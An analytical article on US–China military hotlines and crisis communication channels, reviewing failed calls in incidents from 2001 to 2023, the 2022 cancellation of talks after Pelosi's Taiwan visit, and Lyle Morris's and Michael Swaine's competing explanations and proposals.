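# Lyle Morris on US–China military hotlines and crisis communication

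## The US–China military channels and how they have failed

Since 1997 the United States and China have agreed on hotlines and regular talks meant to keep an accident between their forces from growing into a war. US officials call these links guardrails, but their record is poor. After several serious incidents Chinese officials did not take American calls, and in August 2022 Beijing called off three sets of military talks in a single announcement. Lyle Morris, an American analyst of China's armed forces, thinks more hotlines will not help because Beijing and Washington want different things from them. Morris and Marcrum (2022) made that case in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* on 27 July, six days before the visit to Taiwan that set off the August break.

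Morris worked from 2011 to 2022 at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute, where he led projects on Chinese military modernisation and Asia-Pacific security. From 2019 to 2021 he was country director for China in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, advising on the Pentagon's relations with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party. Asia Society's *Lyle J. Morris* lists him as a senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis. In *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, Morris (2026) complained that the Chinese doctrinal texts outsiders depend on are becoming scarce. His co-author on hotlines, Kyle Marcrum, was a US Army colonel then studying at the Army War College.

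### Who talks to whom

People in the field use the term "mil-mil channels" for all regular contact between the two militaries, through phone links, scheduled talks and visits. The best-known link runs between the two presidents. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on it in 1997, and Clinton said it would "make it easier to confer at a moment's notice". Two years later, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and the Chinese side did not answer the American call, according to *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms* (Stokes and Cooper, 2020).

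The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) connects the two defence ministries. George W. Bush raised the idea with Hu Jintao in September 2007, and officials signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008. *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* (Patterson, 2008) traces the years of talks that preceded it. China described the link's purpose much as the United States did. In *China, US agree on military hotline* (Xinhua, 2008), officials spoke of instant contact between defence and military leaders, "especially in emergencies". Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call in April 2008 and used it partly to congratulate his counterpart, Liang Guanglie, on becoming minister (Baker, 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*).

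Nobody can simply pick up the DTL and be talking to a general. One capital sends the other a request for a call or video conference on encrypted lines, and the two then settle who will speak and when. A later annex on military crises, whose text the USC U.S.-China Institute reproduces, lays down the steps:

- The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal with the names of both officials, the reason and a time. Normally it gives 48 hours' notice; in a crisis it need give none.
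- The other side should reply in writing, yes or no, within 24 hours.
- If the official requested is unavailable, either side may propose someone else.
- The two sides should try to complete an agreed call within 48 hours of the proposal.

The procedure is voluntary, so a ministry can take most of a day to reply and then decline without violating it. The Associated Press (2023) described the 2008 pact as even looser, allowing 48 hours or more for a response, but added that the pact does not prevent top officials from talking immediately.

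It is also unclear whom the US defence secretary should call in Beijing. The defence minister is the secretary's counterpart by title, but the party's Central Military Commission controls the PLA. Lloyd Austin, defence secretary under Joe Biden, spent months trying to reach General Xu Qiliang, the commission's deputy chairman. In April 2022, more than a year into the job, Austin spoke to the minister, Wei Fenghe, instead, the Associated Press (2022) reported. Lower-ranking officials also use the DTL. In August 2021 Michael Chase, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, used it for a secure video conference with Huang Xueping, a PLA major general. According to the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy's *First Military Contact Between US and China Took Place on August 27*, this was the two militaries' first contact on managing risk since Biden took office seven months earlier.

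The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) sets up regular meetings between the US and Chinese militaries about safety at sea and in the air. The two defence chiefs signed it in Beijing in January 1998, after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. The text, the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, provides for a yearly meeting of two or three days, with each delegation led by an admiral or general. The two sides take turns hosting and set the agenda by consensus. Working groups of specialists study particular items, and the two sides can agree to hold a special meeting on a specific concern. Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for US forces in the region, runs the talks for the United States. Its officers use them to review unsafe encounters between ships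 and aircraft and to argue about the rules of behaviour.

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks (DPCT) are held at a higher level and deal with policy. They have taken place roughly once a year since 2005, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*. The US deputy assistant secretary of defense for China and the deputy director of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation chaired the fifteenth round, in Beijing in January 2020. The US delegation also included representatives from the Joint Staff, Indo-Pacific Command and the embassy (U.S. Department of Defense, 2020). The talks help set the year's programme of military contacts. Under the DTL annex, the two sides also use them to review how many hotline calls they made and what became of each proposal.

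The newest of these forums dates from Morris's time at the Pentagon. On 28 and 29 October 2020, defence officials met by video as the Crisis Communications Working Group, now the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. According to the Pentagon's account, quoted in Republic World's *US, Chinese military hold talks on crisis communication to reduce risk*, they discussed the concepts of crisis communication, prevention and management, and agreed that mechanisms for timely contact in a crisis were important. The group lets the two sides discuss how they would talk in an emergency, but doesn't give them a new line to call.

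Morris and Marcrum count two hotline agreements, those of 1997 and 2008. Stokes and Cooper list more, including a 2013 link between the presidents' special representatives, which may never have come online, and a 2015 cyber hotline that seems to have collapsed with the rest of that year's cyber deal. A space line, also announced in 2015, was meant to connect the two countries' technical centres directly. Warnings of possible satellite collisions had previously gone from the US space operations centre through the Pentagon, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing before reaching a Chinese official. These additions do not much affect Morris's argument, which concerns leaders and defence chiefs, but they suggest that a narrow technical line may be easier to set up than one for generals.

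### Calls that went nowhere

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, forcing the American crew to land on China's Hainan Island. Neither government used the presidential hotline. Morris and Marcrum write that Chinese officials did not answer any American calls for 24 hours. John Keefe, who worked in the US embassy at the time, remembered it as "the day of phone calls not returned".

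The DTL did not exist at the time of the EP-3 collision in 2001. It had been in service for about a year by March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, who was advising the US chief of naval operations at the time, told the Associated Press that when the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang." Military officials from the two sides spoke some 24 hours later, about the same delay as in 2001.

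In 2016, the PLA seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. Morris and Marcrum say only that the DTL was apparently not used, which is weaker evidence of failure than a refused call. Washington may have expected no answer, or officials may have found it easier to get the drone back by other means.

The clearest refusal came after a US fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023. The balloon had crossed the United States; Washington said it was for spying, and Beijing said it was a weather balloon. Within hours Austin asked to speak to Wei on the crisis line, and Wei declined. The two men had last spoken in November, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). Five days after the shootdown, China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Outsiders could still attribute the silences of 2001 and 2009 to slow staff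 work or an undecided leadership, but in 2023 the ministry presented the refusal as a decision and gave American conduct as the reason. This case therefore supports Morris's view better than the others do, though it was not the most dangerous, since the balloon carried no crew and was already down when Austin called.

Asked about the episode, Morris told the Associated Press he worried that an "EP-3 type incident", like the 2001 collision, would happen again, this time amid much greater hostility and mistrust, "where that could go wrong in a hurry". He was at least as concerned about the political relationship as about the hotline.

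Accounts differ on how often the two sides use the DTL. Morris and Marcrum say they use it regularly, but only for routine business. Stokes and Cooper, relying on the political scientist Robert Pape, say the two sides used it four times between its opening and 2014. Both may be right, since the periods differ and Pape's figure can hardly include test calls or every contact between lower officials. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff answered test calls and calls offering good wishes for a Chinese holiday. When Americans raised anything more sensitive, the staff said they would check with their leadership and call back, and then, in Sedney's words, "Nothing would happen." His account fits either count, and if he is right, regular routine use is little evidence that the line would work in a crisis.

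"Only routine" is a little too strong, however, because senior Chinese officers will talk in tense periods, at least when they want to raise something themselves or when the American has a reassurance to offer. A 2016 Pentagon report cited by Stokes and Cooper records that the PLA used the DTL to request a call with the US chief of naval operations after American operations in the South China Sea. During another tense period, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke to his PLA counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. But in the incidents above, no senior Chinese officer took an American call in the first hours after a collision, a standoff or a shootdown.

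### The cancelled talks of August 2022

Beijing has also called off scheduled talks in protest, including well before 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) lists suspensions of crisis channels during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, after the Belgrade bombing and after the EP-3 collision. Stokes and Cooper cite the Australian analyst John Garnaut's claim that China twice cut the DTL hotline itself for long periods. In 2018, China responded to US sanctions on the PLA's procurement arm by canceling the second meeting of a new dialogue between the two joint staffs.

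It is harder to assign fault for what happened in December 2020, when the PLA failed to appear for a three-day MMCA session by video. In U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *PLA a ‘No-Show’ for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020), Admiral Phil Davidson called this another example of China not honouring its agreements. The Chinese side replied that the Americans had tried to force a meeting without an agreed agenda. The complaint had some basis in the text of the 1998 agreement, which requires consensus on the agenda. The meetings resumed in 2021.

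Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei on 2 and 3 August 2022, the most senior American politician to do so since Speaker Newt Gingrich in 1997. Beijing had reacted fairly mildly to Gingrich's visit (Shattuck, 2026, *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*). This time the PLA held large live-fire exercises around the island and fired missiles over it. Japan's defence minister said that five landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone. The White House summoned the Chinese ambassador on the night of 4 August to protest, according to *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022).

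The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied with a list of eight measures, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The ministry cancelled the Theater Commanders Talk, the DPCT and the MMCA meetings. It suspended climate talks with the United States and cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and narcotics. The list did not include economic and trade talks. Beijing announced separate sanctions on Pelosi and her family.

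Some of the three military cancellations mattered more than others. The DPCT had never been called off in 17 years, and the two sides used them to plan their other contacts and review their hotline calls. The MMCA meetings had lapsed before. The theatre commanders' talk ought to have been the most useful of the three in an emergency. The PLA's theatre commands are its regional headquarters, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022) translates the cancelled item as a phone call between the commanders on each side. But such talks seem to have hardly been happening before Beijing cancelled them, at least with Admiral John Aquilino, who had led Indo-Pacific Command since 2021. He later told lawmakers that he had a standing request to meet the commanders of the Eastern and Southern theatres and that neither had ever accepted,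 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows ‘Concerning Lack of Interest’ in Talks, DOD Says*.

The links at the top stayed open, at least formally. John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesman, said on 5 August that the two militaries could still talk "at very senior levels", in remarks printed in Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022). Jacob Stokes, one of the two analysts who had compiled the longer list of hotlines, counted four links as "all possibly still functioning":

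- Biden and Xi Jinping
- the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the senior Chinese diplomat Yang Jiechi
- Austin and Wei
- Milley and Li

In an email quoted in *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing's Military Action Around Taiwan* (Xue, 2022), Stokes described the cancelled talks as lower-level, more scripted and better at building understanding over time. If that is right, the announcement of 5 August removed very little that anyone would have used during an incident. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, went further a week later, accusing China of cutting off channels for "risk reduction and crisis communication" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Call by Kurt Campbell*, 2022). He was right about risk reduction, but "crisis communication" describes little on the list besides the theatre commanders' call.

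It better fits what happened on the lines Beijing had not cancelled. Politico, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that top Chinese officers did not return several Pentagon calls that week; the South China Morning Post's *China ‘justified’ in cancelling defence talks with US* relayed the story. The ministers did speak that November, before the balloon. But the two chiefs of staff, whose link nobody had cancelled, talked in July 2022 and not again until December 2023, according to Clark's *Brown Speaks With Chinese Counterpart*.

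On 8 August 2022, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, called the cancellations a "necessary warning", according to Caixin's *China Says Cutting Military Exchanges Is a ‘Necessary Warning’ to U.S* (2022). A year later, Wu said that military communication between the two countries "has not stopped". He also confirmed that China had just attended a US-hosted conference of defence chiefs in Fiji, with 27 nations present, according to the South China Morning Post's *China spells out ‘obstacles’ to resuming high-level military talks with the US*. Shattuck finds that none of the three cancelled talks took place in the rest of 2022 or in 2023, which is consistent with Wu's claim only if attending a multilateral conference counts as communication. A summit between Biden and Xi in November 2023 finally brought the talks back, but the theatre commanders, the officers closest to any collision,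 did not speak until September 2024.

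## Morris's explanation: Beijing wants something else from crisis communication

In June 2022 Lloyd Austin met Wei Fenghe in Singapore and reportedly urged the PLA to take a more active part in crisis communication. Mark Esper, one of Austin's predecessors, had recently written in a memoir that he could quickly reach Wei to clear up misunderstandings. Morris and Marcrum thought such hopes could be misplaced. Their article, which came out the next month, makes the case in roughly five steps:

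- Washington wants hotlines so that the two forces can talk during an incident and calm it down.
- The PLA suspects that Washington wants them as an excuse for provocative military activity near waters and territory that China claims.
- Beijing treats crisis communication, the exchange of messages during an incident, as subordinate to crisis management, the wider effort to steer and end a crisis. In Beijing's version that includes exploiting the crisis. Chinese leaders use contact to signal resolve and assign blame, and they stall until they can negotiate from a position of maximum pressure.
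- Senior PLA officers may not speak to a foreign military in a crisis until Party leaders have approved their talking points.
- Another hotline would therefore change little, and it would give Washington false hope.

The approval rule alone is enough to support the conclusion. If no general may talk until the leadership has settled on a message, calls on a new hotline will go unanswered for as long as they did on the old one, even if every leader in Beijing wants to calm things down. The stalling claim goes further, since it means Beijing would hold back even when it was ready to talk. Morris and Marcrum treat the two as parts of one account, but they are different explanations for the same unanswered call, and much of the evidence fits either.

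### Hotlines as cover for American operations

Chinese officials have stated their objection in public. After reports in May 2021 that Austin had tried three times to arrange talks with Xu Qiliang, the defence ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, said Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific". The remark appears in Haenle (2021), *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*. Paul Haenle, who had been China director at the White House under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, also spoke to Chinese experts that year and found that some Chinese scholars had come to see talks about military operations as endorsing American operations. Some also thought that contact worked against the PLA's efforts to deter, to the extent that it reduced uncertainty.

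A Chinese officer could reasonably think this. Stokes and Cooper draw on Thomas Schelling, the American bargaining theorist, who described how states deter each other with threats that leave something to chance. A mechanism that reduces that element of chance can make one side more willing to risk a crisis. Stokes and Cooper worry about emboldening Beijing, but the same logic applies equally to American reconnaissance flights off the Chinese coast. If a collision is less likely to end in war, the flights carry less risk and Washington can order more of them.

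Morris and Marcrum describe the suspicion without asking whether it has any basis. They would probably answer that it doesn't matter, because they want American leaders to accept the Chinese view and stop trying to change it. A bigger problem for their explanation is that Beijing has signed hotline agreements. Stokes and Cooper point out that it has resisted similar arrangements for coast guards and with nearly all its neighbours, and has made crisis mechanisms a priority only for a direct conventional conflict with the US military. Beijing would be unlikely to make that exception if it saw hotlines purely as cover for American operations.

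### The textbook

Morris and Marcrum's main documentary evidence is the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA's National Defense University wrote for senior officers. They quote three passages from its chapter on military crises. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published the whole chapter in Chinese and English as the PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 7* (2020), and the surrounding text changes what some of the quotations can support.

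According to one passage in the textbook, wise crisis management is more about avoiding unfavourable crises than intervening once they have begun. Morris and Marcrum add that the PLA sees US military actions and posture near China as the triggers of crises, and so considers Washington responsible for removing them. This is their own inference, as the chapter contains no such statement about American forces. The closest it comes is a remark at the end that competition among major powers is the main cause of frequent military crises. To prevent crises, it recommends early warning, contingency plans and drills, as well as agreements on hotlines, emergency consultations and exchanges of envoys with countries whose interests conflict with China's. Tan's complaint about the American military presence is much better evidence for the inference than the textbook is.

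According to the second quotation, officers should balance "concealed intentions" against the need to communicate, and plan carefully how much they release and when. Morris and Marcrum conclude from this that the PLA may avoid talking to a foreign military for fear of giving something away. But according to the sentences just before the quotation, officers should keep in contact through many channels so that neither side misreads the other. They should generally not cut those channels except in extreme circumstances, and contact matters more as the danger grows. Taken together, the passages mean that officers should keep talking and be careful what they say, which is what most governments would tell their negotiators.

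The quotation about force comes closer to supporting Morris and Marcrum's argument. According to the passage, when threats fail to make an enemy yield, the PLA should use a limited amount of real combat, so that a small battle stops a war or keeps the crisis from escalating. Morris and Marcrum connect this to Xi Jinping's talk of using a small war to deter a large one. Their version of the passage recommends military "coercion", where the CSIS version has "deterrence". They linked to a machine translation by the publisher of the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, but "coercion" may be a reasonable translation. The Chinese word is *weishe*, and *Understanding Weishe* (2025) explains that the PLA uses it for a broader range of activities than "deterrence" suggests, all meant to make an opponent submit.

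Some of the best support for Morris and Marcrum is in passages they do not quote. The textbook recommends using hotline messages, along with envoys and media interviews, to publicise the justice of China's position, seize the "commanding heights of international morality" and isolate opponents. This is close to a written instruction to use a hotline to assign blame. The textbook also describes "crisis guidance", in which a government uses the confusion of a crisis to carry out plans that would be difficult in normal times. Its examples are the American military expansion into Central Asia and the Middle East after the September 2001 attacks, and China's decision in 2008 to send warships to the waters off Somalia.

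The chapter gives less support to the idea that Beijing stalls. It says decisions should be made quickly and "without hesitation", and it tells officers to use arrangements set up in peacetime to strengthen contact while also moving forces as needed. It calls crisis management essentially an art of compromise. So the chapter supports the idea that Beijing sees communication as one tool to use alongside force and publicity, but it doesn't show that Beijing plans to leave calls unanswered.

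It is unclear how well any textbook predicts conduct. Two years after the PLA's university advised officers to keep channels open, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks, and six months after that Wei declined Austin's call about the balloon. Chinese leaders may have thought the circumstances extreme, or they may not have considered the textbook at all. But an analyst who discounts the advice on open channels because Beijing did not follow it has to be equally careful with the advice on small battles. Tønnesson, in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, treats de-escalation as China's established precedent and asks what might lead Beijing to depart from it. Morris wrote in 2026 that reasonable analysts can draw different conclusions from the partial sources available.

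### Effective control

Morris has since put these ideas into a larger framework in his 2025 paper, *China's Views on Escalation and Crisis Management and Implications for the United States*. SMA's *China’s Views on Escalation and Crisis Management* (2025) summarises a talk he gave under the same title that March to a speaker series for Indo-Pacific Command. A German Marshall Fund podcast discussed the paper in April. The podcast's page, *China’s View on Escalation and Crisis Management*, describes his sources as PLA strategists, authoritative Chinese documents and Western scholarship.

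The scheme's centre is a Chinese doctrine called "effective control" (*youxiao kongzhi*), which Morris says is meant to guide political and military decisions as a crisis unfolds. It has four elements:

- **Shaping the situation:** China influences events through its messages to the adversary and to its own public.
- **Controlling escalation:** China pursues its aims in the crisis while avoiding conventional war.
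- **Curbing the war:** China carries out scaled attacks, for instance on computer networks or infrastructure, to press the adversary into submission.
- **Winning the war:** If open fighting comes anyway, China uses everything it has to win.

Morris stresses that the doctrine mixes deterrence with compellence. Deterrence means trying to stop an adversary from doing something, such as sending an aircraft carrier towards Taiwan. Compellence means trying to change what the adversary is already doing, for example by making it withdraw a carrier that is already there. If Beijing is attempting compellence, it may not want a quick, reassuring phone call at all, because the pressure depends on the Americans staying worried.

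The third element also suggests how a call could go wrong even if someone answers. A Chinese general could sincerely describe a strike on a power grid as a way of curbing war, while an American general would probably think the war had started. A clearer line would let them discover this disagreement sooner but would not settle it.

In the same talk, Morris said that deterrence for China is mainly about keeping the risk of war low until conditions favour it. That gives Beijing a reason to answer the phone when an accident threatens to start a war too early. Li Zuocheng, for example, took Mark Milley's calls about whether the United States was about to attack. Effective control therefore seems to imply that Beijing would withhold contact while it thought it could steer the crisis, and talk once it feared losing control. The 2022 article's emphasis on stalling fits this pattern less well.

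### Slow or deliberate?

The main alternative to Morris's explanation is that the Chinese system is slow to make decisions. Stokes and Cooper mention the fear that Beijing might stall deliberately, but add that an unanswered call, or a promise to call back, may partly reflect divided decision-making at the top. They quote Evan Medeiros, a former senior director for Asia at the National Security Council, who blamed the hotlines' poor record on "the collective nature" of the Chinese system. In 2020 neither of China's two leading foreign-policy officials, Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, sat on the Central Military Commission, so news from diplomats had to pass from one body to another before it reached the PLA's leaders.

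Morris and Marcrum accept part of this, since the need for Party approval is one of their premises. The textbook also supports them here, with its insistence that the military "must always obey and serve political needs". They would probably reply that Beijing uses the delay. "While stalling", they write, the PLA prepares to move to armed conflict and so put pressure on its adversary. That could well be true, but any military would use a day's pause to prepare, including one whose leaders were still arguing about what to say.

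In the surveillance-ship standoff of March 2009, officials spoke after a day's silence. Haenle, who was then on the National Security Council staff, recalls that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. A slow approval process explains this better than a search for leverage does, because Beijing talked once it had had time to decide. In the 2023 balloon episode, however, silence had become a policy by the fifth day after the shootdown, when the defence ministry was still refusing to talk and was publicly explaining why.

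Xi has concentrated power, which makes slow committees a less convincing explanation for recent cases. In Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Amanda Hsiao of the International Crisis Group notes that China has been moving away from the collective, institutionalised decisions of the Deng Xiaoping era. Answers should come faster with fewer people to consult, though they might come more slowly if nobody dares speak before Xi does. The two militaries' crisis communications working group was still discussing ways to communicate "expediently" in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

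Haenle also objects more broadly to how Morris and Marcrum use history in their article. Unanswered calls tend to get more publicity than incidents the two militaries settle by talking. The article lists only failures, so it can't show how often contact fails.

Crisis communication can also fail when neither side is manipulating it. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. According to the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, Michael Swaine and Harvard's Iain Johnston led the American side of a project that ran simulations and dialogues with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers for more than 15 years. Simulations can't show what serving commanders would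 do, but this one suggests that some of what Morris attributes to strategy could be honest misreading.

### How much Beijing fears an accident

Chinese leaders may think a collision is less likely to escalate into war than American officials do. The textbook distinguishes accidental crises from deliberate ones and describes the risk of an accidental crisis getting out of control as "generally rather small". An officer who believed that would see little urgent need for a hotline to handle collisions.

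The same writers are less calm elsewhere in the chapter, where they argue that timely communication can settle an accident before it becomes a crisis if the countries have no fundamental conflict of interest. If they do, an unexpected event is very likely to increase hostility, though the writers still think the parties can always find a balance of interests through bargaining. This implies a limited role for a military hotline, because communication works best between the countries that need it least, and between rivals the outcome depends on politics.

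Other Chinese writers worry more about accidental escalation. Zhang Tuosheng, a scholar at Peking University, has argued in an essay in CSIS's *中国国际军事安全危机行为研究* ("Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises") that even a minor accidental crisis carries a serious danger of a shot fired by mistake, and that the risk rises sharply if one side misjudges what kind of crisis it is in. CNA, an American research organisation, reviewed PLA writings on the control of war and found growing awareness in parts of the PLA that conflict could come from accidental or inadvertent escalation. *Planning for Escalation*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), raises concerns about overconfidence. PLA writers barely acknowledge that an opponent may misread steps they regard as de-escalatory, and it is unclear how the PLA would handle a situation it had not evaluated beforehand.

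This helps explain why some Chinese scholars favour military contact. Joel Wuthnow of the US National Defense University observes in Hsiao and colleagues that an accidental war could do great harm to China's development. Zhang has called for more dialogue. So has Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at the PLA's own National Defense University, who wanted high-level exchanges to "dispel doubts" between the two armies. Wuthnow doubts that top PLA officers share the civilians' outlook. Few members of the Central Military Commission appointed in October 2022 had dealt with Americans. He also thinks that hotline proposals have little influence in the Chinese bureaucracy without a prior political agreement, because Chinese negotiators care more about principles while American negotiators care more about practical steps.

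A writer can support dialogue and still favour escalation. Zhang counted the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 as a success for Chinese crisis management, even though the PLA had test-fired missiles to within about 56 kilometres of Taiwan's two main commercial ports. He called the general approach "fighting without breaking". Chen Xiancai of Xiamen University went further, writing that escalation is "often the only way to effectively resolve a conflict". Hsiao concludes from these civilian essays that Beijing uses escalation to make its adversaries feel the risk and has little interest in mechanisms that would make American operations safer. Morris reached a very similar conclusion from PLA doctrine, and their agreement is stronger evidence because they used different sources.

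Chinese leaders can fear a war and still find Washington's fear of it useful, so it is probably too simple to say that they rate the danger lower than Washington does. Stokes and Cooper cite a newspaper report that Beijing had forbidden its officers to shoot first in a confrontation with US forces. They think that, if the report was right, Chinese leaders doubted they could control a conventional fight with the Americans.

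### August 2022 as a test

Beijing cancelled talks with Washington over Nancy Pelosi's visit nine days after Morris and Marcrum published their article, which made the article look prophetic. The cancellations fit their general claim that Beijing puts political goals ahead of communication. They may also strengthen that claim slightly, since cancelling the talks could only work as a punishment if Beijing believed Washington valued them more than Beijing did.

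But the cancellations were not an example of stalling, because Beijing announced them at once, gave a reason, and mostly called off scheduled meetings. Someone could have predicted them without reading a PLA textbook, because Beijing had also suspended military contacts in protest in 1996, 1999 and 2001.

The calls that senior Chinese officers reportedly did not return that week are better evidence. The PLA was firing missiles over Taiwan in exercises it had planned itself, so Chinese leaders could hardly have been caught by surprise, as they might have been in 2001. That makes slow decision-making a weaker explanation for the silence. It is hard to tell whether the officers were buying time, as Morris and Marcrum would expect, or ignoring the calls as part of the punishment.

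## What Morris proposes, and how the revived talks compare

Morris and Marcrum ended their 2022 article by advising US officials to treat crisis communication as part of deterrence, settle who does what inside the US government during a crisis with China, and talk to Beijing about what "crisis management" means. Only the last of these needs China's agreement. Morris gave further advice in 2025. By then the two militaries were meeting again, so the recommendations can be compared with what the governments have done.

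### Calling to show resolve

Morris and Marcrum want Washington to treat crisis management as a type of deterrence and crisis communication as one of its tools. In support, they cite the Pentagon's own strategy, since two of the four priorities in its 2022 fact sheet concern deterrence. American officials usually want to phone Beijing to calm an incident down. Under this proposal, an official who got through would instead aim to show that Washington would not give way to pressure or manipulation.

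This is close to what Morris and Marcrum accuse Beijing of doing. They would presumably answer that a side using the line to bargain will beat one using it to soothe. A more practical problem is that a hotline nobody answers is as useless for warnings as for reassurance. While Chinese officials were not taking calls, Washington would have to show resolve another way, by speaking publicly or moving forces, and they don't say which they prefer.

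Morris's advice of March 2025 goes further in the same direction. According to SMA's summary of his talk, he wanted American decision-makers to learn the doctrine of effective control and its particular language, and to stop China from controlling the story of a crisis and blaming its adversaries. He also wanted them to show that China's "gray zone" actions, meaning coercion short of war, carry significant penalties, and to leave no doubt that Washington and its allies would act firmly if China threatened their interests in the region. None of this needs Beijing's consent. But the advice on penalties is hard to assess without knowing which ones Morris would impose, and for what. A penalty that deters a dangerous interception by a Chinese fighter might not deter a coast guard patrol.

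### Preparing for the silence

The recommendation about the US bureaucracy is the least dramatic of the three and probably the best. Morris and Marcrum think American agencies are poorly equipped to coordinate a timely response to a crisis with China. The National Security Council would be the natural body to coordinate Indo-Pacific Command, the defence secretary's office, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing, but they doubt it has enough staff. The official definition of "crisis management" they quote concerns terrorism and comes from a US military manual on helping civil authorities. They propose a clear chain of command, with points of contact in each agency and prepared options for public messaging, which officials would rehearse and stress-test.

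Beijing can't suspend an American rehearsal, and the preparation would be useful whether Chinese officials stay silent out of calculation or because they are waiting for approval. In both cases Washington should expect perhaps a day without an answer, during which somebody has to decide what to tell the press and whether the next reconnaissance flight goes ahead. Morris's later advice on blame also depends on this work, since Washington can hardly contest Beijing's account of a collision before US agencies have agreed on their own.

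Beijing could not undo the arrangement, but a new administration in Washington could drop it. The officials who had rehearsed it would also move on to other jobs. Nor would it shorten the silence or reveal what the PLA is doing in the meantime.

### Agreeing on what a crisis is

Morris and Marcrum also wanted the two militaries to revive their crisis communications working group. They suggested renaming it the "Crisis Management Working Group" and using it to explore what each side means by a crisis. They wrote that it should concentrate on the "ends" of preventing and de-escalating crises.

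This is hard to reconcile with their advice on deterrence. They tell American policymakers to stop seeing crisis management as a way to de-escalate, then propose a crisis management group whose purpose is de-escalation. Perhaps they mean that Washington should be conciliatory in peacetime talks and firm once a crisis starts, but they don't say so. A Chinese officer who had read the article might reasonably wonder whether the American on the phone would be conciliatory or firm.

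The working group did come back, but with "Prevention" added to its name instead of "Management". According to Michael Swaine's 2026 crisis manual for the Quincy Institute, Chinese participants in the official military talks have resisted improving crisis management on its own. They also want to discuss the American policies they believe cause the crises, which is what they mean by prevention. The Americans accept that prevention belongs on the agenda but don't want to get bogged down in arguments about basic policy.

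A discussion of definitions would therefore soon raise the main dispute. If Beijing thinks preventing a crisis means fewer American ships and aircraft near China, a shared glossary will only make the disagreement easier to see. The glossary may still be worth having, because officers who know what the other side means by a word are less likely to misread a message that contains it. But the talks last only as long as Beijing wants to attend them, so they are the least durable of the three proposals.

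### Swaine's alternative

Swaine agrees with a good deal of Morris's description of Chinese behaviour. In his account, Chinese leaders assign blame in order to seize the initiative and leave it to the Americans to de-escalate, and some in the PLA argue that keeping Washington uncertain helps to deter it. He draws his conclusions largely from the 15 years of simulations and dialogues that he helped lead. The US Defense Intelligence Agency and Pacific Command paid for the project, and a Beijing foundation connected with the PLA ran the Chinese side. But where Morris wants Washington to push back harder, Swaine wants each side to reassure the other as well as deter it. He makes several proposals:

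- Washington would reaffirm that it is open to any outcome for Taiwan, including unification, if it comes about peacefully, without coercion and with the consent of both sides of the strait. China's top leaders would declare that they have set no deadline for unification and still intend to achieve it by peaceful means.
- One or two trusted people on each side, ideally former officials with close ties to their governments, would open a "non-conversation" channel. They could speak frankly without committing anyone, and help each government work out what the other's signals meant. Swaine says such a channel has existed before and helped considerably, but that none exists today.
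- Operational headquarters would have links that staff monitor around the clock, for example between the US command in the Pacific and the operations department of the PLA's Joint Staff.
- Both governments would endorse a common set of crisis guidelines. Participants in unofficial talks have already agreed on a version, and the official working group has discussed many of them, but without a final agreement.

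Most of this needs Chinese consent, and Beijing's record on links between operational commands is discouraging. Two Chinese theatre commanders did not accept Admiral Aquilino's invitations, and Beijing cancelled the theatre commanders' talks in 2022. An informal channel might be more likely to survive, because it has no scheduled meetings for a foreign ministry to cancel. But Swaine writes that Xi's purges may leave subordinates unwilling to lead a negotiation in which they might seem to concede something. A retired official talking privately to Americans during a crisis would surely have the same worry.

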